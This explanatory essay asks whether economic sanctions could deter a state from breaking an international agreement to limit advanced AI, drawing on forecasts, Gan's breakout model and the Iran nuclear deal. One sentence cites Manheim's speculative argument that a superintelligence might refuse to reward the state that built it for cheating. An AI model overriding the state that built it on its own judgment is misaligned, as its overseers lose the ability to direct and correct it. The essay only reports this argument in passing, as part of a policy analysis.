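# Slow Sanctions and Fast AI Progress: Judging Whether Economic Penalties Can Deter a Violator in Time

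## The argument and the assumptions it needs

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or technology that one or more states impose on another state to make it change its policy. They range from a ban on selling one kind of machine to a near-total cut-off from foreign banks and markets. Several proposals for an international agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on the threat of sanctions to keep states from breaking the rules. A common objection is that sanctions would work too slowly. They tend to take years to do serious damage, while AI systems have been improving from month to month. A government that expects AI to give it a commanding position in the world within a few years may put up with the damage until then.

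Critics usually make this objection in a sentence or two, but it rests on four assumptions. Whether they hold depends on who is threatening whom, with what, and when.

### What an agreement would forbid

No government has yet signed an agreement to keep AI below a set level of capability. But the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement did not end the competition between the two countries, and in the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

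The most useful text for seeing what a real limit might contain is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost all mental work, until it can be built safely. The coalition would do this mainly by controlling compute, the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are low enough to ban a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model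 released in early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The draft also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. It bans some research too, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations (about a third as many each year, on the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite). A state could therefore break the agreement by training too large a model, hiding chips, or letting its researchers continue forbidden work.

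A violator is a state that does any of this, or one that never signed but pursues AI work that a coalition has forbidden. The sender is the state or coalition that threatens or imposes sanctions. Scher and colleagues treat sanctions, along with diplomacy, as the "standard" first response to a violation, and hold direct disruption of the project in reserve. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would use economic threats earlier, to create an agreement rather than protect one. The paper argues that China will refuse any deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to seek a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. Such a threat raises the same question of whether economic pressure can work in time.

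### Deterring a violation and reversing one

Sanctions can work before or after a violation begins. The likely penalty can deter a government from starting a forbidden project. If the government has already started, sanctions can reverse the violation by causing losses that persuade it to stop.

To reverse a violation, sanctions must work before the project succeeds. In that time, other states have to discover the project, agree on a response and impose it, and the losses have to mount until the government gives in. Deterrence has no such deadline, but it requires the violator to believe, when it decides whether to go ahead, that its total losses will be larger than its gain.

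The distinction also affects how to read the historical record. A threat that deters never has to be carried out, so the sanctions on record are largely cases in which the threat had already failed. In a later post on countries that stay outside its proposed agreement, MIRI points to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and suffered crippling sanctions. Sanctions plainly failed to reverse North Korea's weapons program, but the case shows much less about deterrence, because nobody can count the governments that gave up the idea of a bomb after seeing North Korea's isolation.

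### The argument in four premises

The argument uses two more terms. The threshold is the level of AI capability that the violator believes would make the violation worthwhile. It may be superintelligence or something well short of it. Breakout time is the time from the start of the violation until the violator reaches the threshold.

1. The violator expects to reach the threshold at a certain date.
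2. Sanctions will cause it serious pain only after that date.
3. Reaching the threshold ends the pain or makes it bearable.
4. The prize is worth more than the cost that the violator pays until then.

Therefore the threat of sanctions does not stop the violator.

MIRI accepts a version of this as a danger to its own plan. A state that believes it can reach superintelligence before others can stop it may "dash for the finish line". Other states would probably try to sabotage the project. But if they have their own chips and doubt that sabotage will work, they may abandon the agreement and join the race, so one confident violator could cause the whole agreement to collapse. MIRI argues that a coalition in control of chips and chip factories can make such a dash a "losing bet". This relies much more on denying the violator its inputs and, in the last resort, disabling its hardware than on general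 economic penalties.

The clearest concession that economic penalties could come too late is from researchers who want to use them against the superpowers. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* examines the position of middle powers, states too weak to compete seriously for superintelligence or to halt the superpowers on their own. It concludes that a superpower's AI program, if left to run, would probably end in a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to get its way against all rivals and keep that position. The same group later designed a binding agreement under which middle powers would jointly penalize whoever continued such a program, up to full economic isolation. But the group grants that once superpowers think superintelligence is within reach, they may accept "staggering temporary costs" for a chance at total victory, and even complete isolation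 may not dissuade them.

One commenter on the proposal argued that leaders in Washington or Beijing will absorb enormous economic costs for a chance at decisive advantage if they believe superintelligence is two to five years away. One of the proposal's authors called this reasonable and said it was why the proposal includes harsher measures, such as a recognized right of self-defense. But the author still thought severe economic measures could slow the superpowers' AI programs, giving the middle powers more time to prepare military deterrence.

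Neither side of this exchange backed its view with figures, and the answer could change depending on where in the range of two to five years the project falls. Sanctions that take three years to hurt would come too late for a two-year project but in time for a five-year one. The author's reply also changes the purpose of sanctions from changing a government's mind to delaying the date in premise 1. A sender can do that by withholding chips or other inputs, even if the violator's leaders feel no pain.

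The timing argument holds that sanctions fail because little of their cost arrives before the threshold. The concession goes further, because the middle-power group fears that a superpower would accept even a very large and prompt cost for a prize that is larger still. Faster sanctions would address the worry about timing but would do little to deter a superpower pursuing a prize of unlimited value.

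### How large the violator thinks the prize is

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. His definition, quoted in *Counter Considerations on AI Arms Races*, requires advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns of a similar outcome, a "strategic monopoly" on power, and compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Accounts of how a modest lead could grow so large usually start with AI that does AI research. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the first group to automate this work uses each generation of AI to build a better one. It then turns its widening lead into economic, industrial and finally military superiority, and interferes with its rivals' programs on the way.

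There are good reasons to doubt that the prize would be so complete, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects several. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. Other analysts expect spies to pass the winner's methods to rivals before the lead is worth much. Even brilliant ideas also have to go through procurement and production before they become weapons or wealth.

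For deterrence, though, what the violator believes about the prize matters more than the truth, and governments appear to differ in their beliefs. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. A company's willingness to invest in a growing market is weak evidence about a government's willingness to lose its foreign trade. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, nonetheless cited an Alibaba roadmap toward superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, as a sign that states will not hold back.

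The prize may also carry risks that have nothing to do with sanctions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, the belief that it would makes racing both attractive and extremely dangerous. Rivals who share the belief have a reason to go to war before they lose the race, and a state in a hurry may lose control of what it builds. A government that takes these risks seriously will value the prize less, and may decide it isn't worth pursuing at all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a game-theory model to reach a similar conclusion, that a moratorium on superintelligence need not go against a state's self-interest. In such a case even modest sanctions could tip the decision. But this depends on leaders believing in the danger, and a government that has already decided to violate an agreement probably discounts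 it.

### Why a slow penalty can still deter

Sanctions can still deter a government even if they will hurt only after it crosses the threshold. Suppose a government knows that its project will succeed in two years, that sanctions will begin to hurt in four, and that they will then cost it more than the project is worth for as long as they last. If it expects to bear the full losses, it has good reason not to pursue the project, because the delay postpones those losses without reducing them.

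A little algebra shows where the delay comes in. Let *p* be the violator's own estimate of its chance of reaching the threshold, and *V* the value it places on the prize. Let *B* be the losses it expects from sanctions before the threshold date, and *A* the losses it expects after that date if the sanctions stay in place, with all three amounts expressed in present value. Finally, let *s* be the share of *A* that it would still suffer after a success. The violator gains by going ahead if

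*pV* > *B* + (1 − *p*)*A* + *psA*.

The four-premise argument sets *p* at 1 and *s* at 0, so the losses after the threshold drop out and the condition becomes *V* > *B*, which compares the prize with the early losses alone. Slow sanctions do make *B* small. But if success cancels none of the later losses, *s* is 1 and the right-hand side becomes *B* + *A*. A violator unsure of success must count part of *A* whatever the value of *s*. At even odds, it must count half of *A* even if success would cancel the rest.

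So slowness weakens a threat only in particular circumstances, one of which is that the violator discounts the future. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a loss of $100 billion due in five years is equivalent to losing about $78 billion today. At 30 percent, it is equivalent to losing only about $27 billion. Ordinary economic reasoning rarely justifies a rate that high, but a leader who fears losing power or a war next year may discount the future that steeply.

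The senders may also tire, which would shrink *A* itself. The commenter on the middle-power proposal raised this too: the United States could pressure coalition members one at a time and make leaving early attractive. The author suggested heavy penalties for members who leave, and added that a country would be hard to tempt if its leaders believed that even the best outcome of superintelligence would leave their own state subjugated. Whether the coalition holds then depends largely on how widely leaders share that belief, and on whether they still hold it after a few years of lost trade.

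The remaining possibility is that success makes the violator too rich to care about the penalties or too strong to punish. Without this assumption, premise 4 compares the prize with only part of the cost. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, calls the plausible gain from defecting "tremendous" but questions whether the defector would keep it. He argues that if states publicly agree in advance that treachery deserves punishment, a superintelligence with broadly human values might refuse to reward the state that built it by cheating. This is speculative, and it would do little to deter a government confident that its AI will obey orders.

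### What a judge of the threat has to estimate

Several quantities decide whether the objection defeats a given threat. They follow in this order, because each estimate relies on the ones before it.

1. **The threshold and the breakout time, as the violator sees them.** An outside forecast matters only so far as the violator shares it. Within the breakout time lies the response window, the part in which other states can still act to any effect.
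2. **The time to first sanction**, from the start of the violation to the first penalty. It covers detection, proof and decision. A snapback can shorten the decision: this is a rule agreed in advance that restores suspended sanctions without a new vote in which one state could block them.
3. **The time to serious pain and the time to concession.** Both run from the first sanction, to large economic losses in the target and to a change in its policy, if one comes. To compare either with the breakout time, one first has to add the time to first sanction.
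4. **The losses before the threshold, set against the prize.** This requires the violator's confidence of success and its discount rate as well as the size of the sanctions.
5. **The losses that would continue after success**, which depend on the senders' patience and on what the new capability would let the violator do about them.
6. **The delay or additional cost that quicker measures could impose** while the response window is open.

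## Estimating when the violator expects to reach its goal

Deterrence depends on when the violator's leaders expect to reach the threshold, whether or not they are right. Suppose sanctions would take three years to hurt. If the leaders expect to succeed in two years, they will foresee little economic harm before then, even if the project will really take ten. If they think it will take ten years, they will foresee seven years of losses before they succeed, even if it would really take only two.

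The true date matters more for reversing a violation. If the overconfident government goes ahead, sanctions have failed to deter it, but they then have eight more years to change its leaders' minds than those leaders planned for.

The estimate requires finding out what the violator's leaders believe about the pace of AI, then converting that belief into a breakout time under the agreement. The conversion is needed because most published forecasts assume that developers face no restrictions, whereas a violator starts from wherever the agreement stopped it.

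### The range of forecasts

Outside forecasts show what an informed government could reasonably believe. Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. Its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends a plan to the US and Chinese governments and also gives a date for superintelligence if they do nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, gave a date for an earlier milestone in a July interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

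*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reviews surveys, forecasting models and technical limits for RAND, an American research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. It focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is roughly as capable as people across a wide range of work. It also summarizes a 2023 review by Epoch AI, a research group, which gives much later dates. Epoch AI combined published forecasts of "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but kept judgment-based forecasts separate from those based on quantitative models.

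| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Rodriguez and Cox | AI does all AI research and development | End of 2028 (median) |
| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence, without decisive action by the US and Chinese governments | 2030 |
| Negele and colleagues | AI matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work | Plausibly 2030 to 2040, possibly earlier |
| Epoch AI's 2023 review, forecasts from judgment | Transformative AI | Mid-2040s (median) |
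| Epoch AI's 2023 review, forecasts from models | Transformative AI | About 2080 to 2090 (median) |

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different events. AI that can do all AI research may take years to transform the wider economy, so Kokotajlo's forecast of 2028 does not directly contradict a median in the mid-2040s. They also differ partly because Epoch AI finished its review in 2023, before the latest advances. But a superintelligence would probably transform the economy within a few years, so a forecast of superintelligence in 2030 still implies much faster progress than the judgment-based median.

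Much of that disagreement is probably about whether AI that does AI research will speed up progress abruptly. Negele and colleagues cite a theoretical study that gives a 40 percent chance that such automation could produce three years of progress in four months. They also report that other researchers reject this view.

Negele and colleagues call it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, but they decline to say that it is likely by any particular date. They argue only that governments should plan for the possibility.

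An estimate of when the violator expects to reach its goal should include the odds it gives to early success as well as its central date, because those odds may matter most to its decision. Negele and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher saw about a 25 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by the early 2030s and a 50 percent chance by the 2040s. A leader with those beliefs would give a central date too distant to worry a sender, but would still see about a one-in-four chance of succeeding before slow sanctions had done much harm. If the prize is large enough, that chance could justify the attempt.

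Forecasts also go out of date quickly. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the median date for AGI was about 50 years away in 2020 and had moved to 2031 by late 2024, according to Negele and colleagues. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo's team had named 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous coding, then moved its dates later. By November 2026, some experts were saying superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, according to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). A government that formed its view in 2024 may therefore expect a very different breakout time from one that formed its view last month, even if both relied on good advice.

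### What leaders in Washington and Beijing believe

A statement of belief is useful here only if it names an event and a date. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, made such a statement in 2025, which Negele and colleagues quote. She said that when officials negotiated the current EU budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, but that they now expected it in 2026. But Europe is an unlikely violator, because it hosts only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

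American leaders talk mostly about winning. In July 2026, Trump told reporters that "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period", which *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) quotes as hostile rhetoric. The remark is evidence about *V*, the value Trump places on winning, but not about how soon he expects anyone to win.

Since September 2026, the word "superintelligence" has been a poor guide to what a speaker means. Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of an era of "super intelligence". An American official who uses the new term may mean any AI. The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026) reports that a few days before the order, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic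 with Xi but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". "It" could refer to the technology, American policy or the American lead.

The US government doesn't have a single view either. Curi reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) that Trump's new task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Rodriguez and Cox mention that Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario of a very fast race. So at least one senior official knows the argument for early dates, though he may not accept it.

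According to The Wire China, most of Beijing's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent. They see current methods as a promising step but probably inadequate, and the country's top leaders have not made AGI a national target. IAPS likewise judges that doubt about language models scaling up to superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in the United States.

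ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer points out that in 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for developing "artificial general intelligence". The sceptic answers that the Chinese phrase can also mean something more mundane, and that a much-publicized state "AI megaproject" spread only $300 million over dozens of small research projects. The spending is better evidence, because a government that expected a decisive technology within a few years would probably have concentrated far more money on it.

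The opposing case relies on China's industrial policy. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the state builds computing centers, funds research and sets standards while companies such as Alibaba turn breakthroughs into products. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also describes AGI as a goal that Chinese companies, institutes and the national government share.

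The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests, because a government can want AGI, believe it possible and fund research toward it while expecting it to take decades. Evidence that China wants AGI therefore doesn't establish when China expects to reach it, and only that date matters for judging whether sanctions would work fast enough.

The signs from Beijing changed somewhat during 2026. In July, Xi asked how people could get along with "thinking machines", according to People's Daily's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). An essay in the Party's main theory journal that week discussed human control in a broad sense that included preserving human judgment. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion hosted at Stanford, contributors contrasted this with the Western focus on existential risk from superintelligence.

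In November the journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that one China specialist called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing AI development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The same post describes Chinese laboratory leaders talking openly about AI that improves itself. jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but do not yet believe in superintelligence.

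On this evidence, China's leaders probably want general AI but do not expect superintelligence within a few years, though this is less certain than it was in spring 2026. Leaders who believe this would expect a forbidden project to take a long time, and they might well fail to finish it, so even slow sanctions would weigh heavily in their decision.

### From a calendar date to a breakout time

Suppose a government believes that unrestrained developers would reach superintelligence in 2030. That date no longer applies under an agreement that has stopped or slowed the work. The government instead needs to estimate how long the violator would take from the day it begins to cheat, starting from the capability that the agreement froze.

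Plan A has the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI advance under supervision until about 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts, then pause and restart in 2040. (Plan A puts the chance of this, or something like it, happening at 5 to 20 percent.) A state that cheated in 2036 would start much closer to superintelligence than one that cheated in 2030, because the AI permitted by then would be much more capable.

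It would also have far more compute. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal collapsed after some years, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as before, "so the whole thing will just go by even faster". Under the plan, data centers built after the deal would therefore be ones that the parties can destroy if the deal breaks down.

Better algorithms could further shorten the time a violator needs. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers who still communicate freely would probably discover a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another participant replied that Plan A includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. If those efforts failed, a violator would reach its goal sooner, even without new chips.

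### How a follower catches up with a paused leader

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the effect of growing compute. The paper is meant as a test that Plan A and similar agreements would have to pass.

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Capability runs from 0, where AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would go from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

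The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Its own research speeds up as it gets more compute and better AI to help with the work. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, 10.6 percent in Gan's main example, so it is fast when the follower is far behind and slows as the follower catches up.

In a simplified version, let *G* be the gap in capability, *a* the follower's own research speed and *δ* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

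*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

Suppose a follower lags the leader by six units of capability and gains one unit a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. While the leader moves at the same speed, the follower stays six months behind. If the leader stops, the formula gives about 12 months for the follower to catch up, twice the original lag, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows. When the gap has halved, diffusion adds only 0.4 units a month, and near the end the follower gains little except from its own research.

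Gan's main example also starts at 12 months, with compute growth and improving AI included. If both countries then agree to pause, they stop trying to raise capability and the gap between them stays fixed, but they keep building data centers. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute doubles the speed of research. A country's research capacity therefore doubles every year, even while it goes unused.

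A follower that starts to cheat after a year faces the same gap with twice the research capacity, and passes the paused leader in 8.61 months. After two years, it has four times the capacity and needs 5.74 months. Doubling capacity does not halve the time because much of the follower's progress still comes from diffusion, which does not depend on its compute. An inspector who compared only the two countries' AI systems would see no change, because the gap between them stays the same.

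### Why the example agreement lasts until month 18.9

Gan then works out how long both governments would choose to keep such an agreement. Each can comply or secretly advance. In the example, mutual compliance is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to the cheater, and an open race is worth 1.0 to each. If inspectors expose the cheating in time, the honest country restarts its own program and both get 1.0, as in an open race.

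The benefit of cheating depends on the chance of exposure. Let *m* be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce against a cheating program, and *w* the number of months in which a response still helps. The chance that inspectors find nothing in that time is e^(−*mw*). Compliance is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)),

which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. With a window of 12 months, *m* has to be about 0.032. This amounts to only a 32 percent chance of catching the cheater in time, but the cheater would lose so much that the risk is enough to deter it. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

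Monitoring also costs money. In the example, each country pays 27*m* and gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0), so it will accept an *m* of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Since *mw* must reach 0.383, the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
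|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Neither government has overtaken the other at that point, but from then on, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation gains over racing, so both would prefer to race. By month 24, cooperation is worth 0.699 after costs, compared with 1.0 for racing.

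The date depends heavily on the assumptions. Cooperation can last until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but it cannot begin if monitoring costs twice as much. It can last only until month 10.9 if either two months pass between a finding and the restart or compute doubles every three months instead of six. Time is even shorter if the two countries have equal compute. At the start of the pause, a follower that is still six months behind but learns nothing from the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, which is too little time for any agreement at the example's monitoring cost.

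### What the model can tell a judge of sanctions

Gan presents the numbers as an illustration. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the example's values for survival and strategic control aren't based on evidence. The finding that a later violator needs less time if the frontier stays frozen while compute grows is more dependable than the specific date. If the agreement also caps the stock of compute, this reason for a shorter breakout time disappears.

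In the model, the response to cheating is to restart development, which reduces the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. Sanctions used instead would have to reduce it by the same 2.2 units, more than two thirds of what the breakout is worth. Unlike sanctions, the restart also takes effect immediately in the main example. If a response has to take effect before the follower catches up, the example allows a delay of only about five months at the start of the pause (12 − 6.89).

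That limit does not settle whether slow sanctions can deter, because Gan's game ends with the breakout and allows no punishment afterward. The model therefore assumes premise 3 of the four-premise argument. It leaves out the deterrent available to a sender who expects to keep sanctions in place after the violator succeeds.

The threat to restart may not be credible either. A race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in the payoffs above, but 80 percent in the full scenario that Gan simulates. At 80 percent, the honest country would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Sanctions have an advantage because a sender can impose them without racing.

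Finally, the breakout time depends on how much compute the violator can use. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that about 99 percent of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centers that governments could declare to one another, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open ones. Under Gan's equations, a hidden program with 1 percent of the leader's research compute would have a tenth of the leader's research capacity. Starting at the paused frontier, it would need about 51 months to make the progress that the leader would make in 18, even if its hidden compute doubled every six months. A violator that wants to move faster has to use its declared data centers, where other states would notice much sooner.

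### Common errors

The estimate should reflect what the violator's leaders would believe about the arrival of superintelligence when they decided to violate the agreement. Analysts often substitute a forecast they trust, so one who expects superintelligence in 2030 may dismiss a threat that a sceptical Beijing would take seriously. It is also a mistake to assume that today's scepticism will last. Governments that doubt superintelligence have little reason to cheat for it, so a government that does cheat will probably have more confident leaders than average. IAPS warns that a sceptical China could be "blindsided" by American success, and such a shock might change its leaders' minds within months. A careful judge would test whether the threat would deter leaders who expect superintelligence soon, as well as the current government.

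The threshold is also not a single sharp event. IAPS points out that reaching superintelligence a week before a rival would not bring supremacy, because supremacy depends on the size of the lead. Negele and colleagues distinguish four milestones that people call AGI: AI that matches humans at AI research, at science more broadly, at all cognitive work, and at all work including physical labor. They suggest that AI might reach them in roughly that order, possibly years apart. A government that wants a lead in AI research could be satisfied with the first, while one that wants to automate its economy would have to wait for the third or fourth.

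The choice of goal can change the breakout time severalfold for the same project. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the frozen leader after 12 months. But the follower's own research runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's pace once it has nobody to learn from, so a leader that observes the whole pause and then restarts still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout time is therefore 12 months if its goal is a temporary lead and more than 39 months if its goal is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. For this reason, Gan treats overtaking as decisive only as an assumption.

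The last error is to measure the breakout time once, when the agreement begins, and keep using that figure. In Gan's example, a follower that starts cheating on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to break out, but one that starts a year into the pause needs only 8.61. Inspectors who discover the violation ten months after it starts would catch it in time in the first case but too late in the second.

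The change is larger for a violator already at the frontier. If the leader cheated at full speed, it would go from automated engineering to superhuman science in 18 months if it started when the pause began, 11.2 months if it started a year later and 6.5 months if it started two years later. Plan A's pause lasts five years. If compute doubled every six months throughout, it would grow a thousandfold and the same formula would give about one month, though an agreement would probably try to prevent that growth. Gan suggests tightening the detection standard as the pause goes on, or scheduling an earlier restart. A sanctions plan likewise needs a new estimate of the breakout time whenever the stock of compute or the permitted level of capability has grown.

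## Counting the months before the first sanction

A violator keeps working while other states prepare their response. If the time to first sanction is ten months and the breakout time is twelve, even the harshest sanctions have only two months to do damage before the violator reaches the threshold.

Negotiators faced the same problem with Iran's nuclear program. In 2015 they settled on a breakout time of one year to give other states time to respond, but critics doubted that a year was enough. Ten years later, European governments used the deal's fast procedure for restoring sanctions, so we can now compare both sides' predictions with what happened.

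### Five stages before a penalty

The first delay before a sanction is the wait for a sign of the violation, such as a sensor reading, an inspector's observation or an intelligence report. A sign can appear within minutes if instruments are running at the site, but may take years if nobody is watching.

Governments then have to confirm the suspected violation. Intelligence agencies look for other evidence before they take a case to a president, and they hesitate to share anything that could expose a source. Inspectors who want to visit a site may have to negotiate with the state they suspect.

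Even when the facts are clear, a violator can deny that it broke the rules. In 2014, under an interim nuclear deal, a research institute reported evidence that Iran had fed gas into an advanced centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. The United States told Iran to stop. Iran replied that it had not violated the deal and would test the machines whenever necessary. The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* uses this case to predict "interpretation wars" under any later agreement. It also predicts that governments that have spent years negotiating a deal will be reluctant to conclude that it is failing.

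The next stage is a political decision. A government may accept that a violation is serious and still prefer to wait, because its own companies would lose business under sanctions, because it hopes talks will succeed, or because it fears the violator will expel the inspectors.

Finally, the penalty has to take effect. Officials draft the measures, legislatures or councils vote on them, and banks and customs officers receive their orders. A coalition that has already drafted its measures can finish these steps in days. The UN Security Council takes longer to impose new sanctions if its members disagree, and any of the five permanent members can veto them.

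### Why the negotiators chose one year

The Iran deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. Iran made the deal with the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran's breakout time was the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium or plutonium for one bomb. Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* puts it at two to three months before the deal and at least a year during the deal's first ten years.

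The extra months came mainly from limits on Iran, which could install only about 6,000 centrifuges, all of an old type, and keep only 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent. The stockpile limit mattered because enriching natural uranium to about 4 percent takes 60 to 70 percent of the work needed for a bomb.

According to the Center for American Progress' *Nuclear Negotiations with Iran Reach a Decision Point* (2015), the year was supposed to give other states enough time to determine whether Iran was trying to build a weapon, make the diplomatic, economic and military decisions needed to stop it, and carry them out.

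The one-year breakout figure seems to have started as an estimate of the time needed for a military strike. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, trace it to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left his post as White House coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. Samore said a year's notice would be more than enough time to destroy the facility. By October, Secretary of State John Kerry was describing the year as an opportunity "to respond", without mentioning force. Chin and Lincy object that a year, though long enough for bombing, is too short for new sanctions to take hold.

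The one-year breakout time was also less exact than it sounded. In *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security*, Beasley and Mehvar (2024) note that experts could derive different breakout times from the same data. The US government kept its own calculations secret, which complicated the talks until the US energy secretary and the head of Iran's atomic energy organization worked out technical compromises.

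### The 2015 debate

The most detailed objection came in *The Iran Time Bomb* (Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh, 2015), which went through the steps that would follow a sign of cheating. Hayden was a former director of the CIA, Heinonen a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate), and Takeyh an Iran specialist.

Hayden and colleagues began with confirmation inside the US government. Several intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and the national nuclear laboratories would want to examine the data, and it could be months before the director of national intelligence was confident enough to take a case to the president. The United States would then pass its evidence to the IAEA, whose inspectors would have to negotiate with Iran for access. Iran could question the evidence, then offer a partial visit while withholding key data and staff.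 Hayden and colleagues thought this too could take months. If the IAEA saw the sign first, little would change, because Washington would want to check the finding for itself.

The case would then go to the Security Council, where the United States would have to persuade Russia and China as well as its allies. This step was estimated to take "at least a few more months". New sanctions could begin only after that, and they would need more time to hurt an economy that the deal had reopened to trade and investment.

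The article gives no total. If "months" means only two in each of the first two steps and "a few" means three, seven of the twelve months would pass before the first sanction.

Richard Nephew, who had worked on Iran's nuclear program in the US government, defended the one-year standard before a Senate committee that August. In *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action and the Military Balance* (Nephew, 2015), he argued that continuous electronic monitoring of Iran's centrifuges would reveal a rush to build a bomb almost immediately, leaving nearly the whole year to respond. The deal's dispute process might take up to 80 days, but that still left time for renewed sanctions and diplomacy.

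Nephew also argued that sanctions probably could not have solved a crisis too urgent to wait 80 days. If other states discovered a weapons program close to completion, he would favor force. A minor breach would leave plenty of time, because another 100 kilograms of low-enriched uranium would hardly shorten the breakout time.

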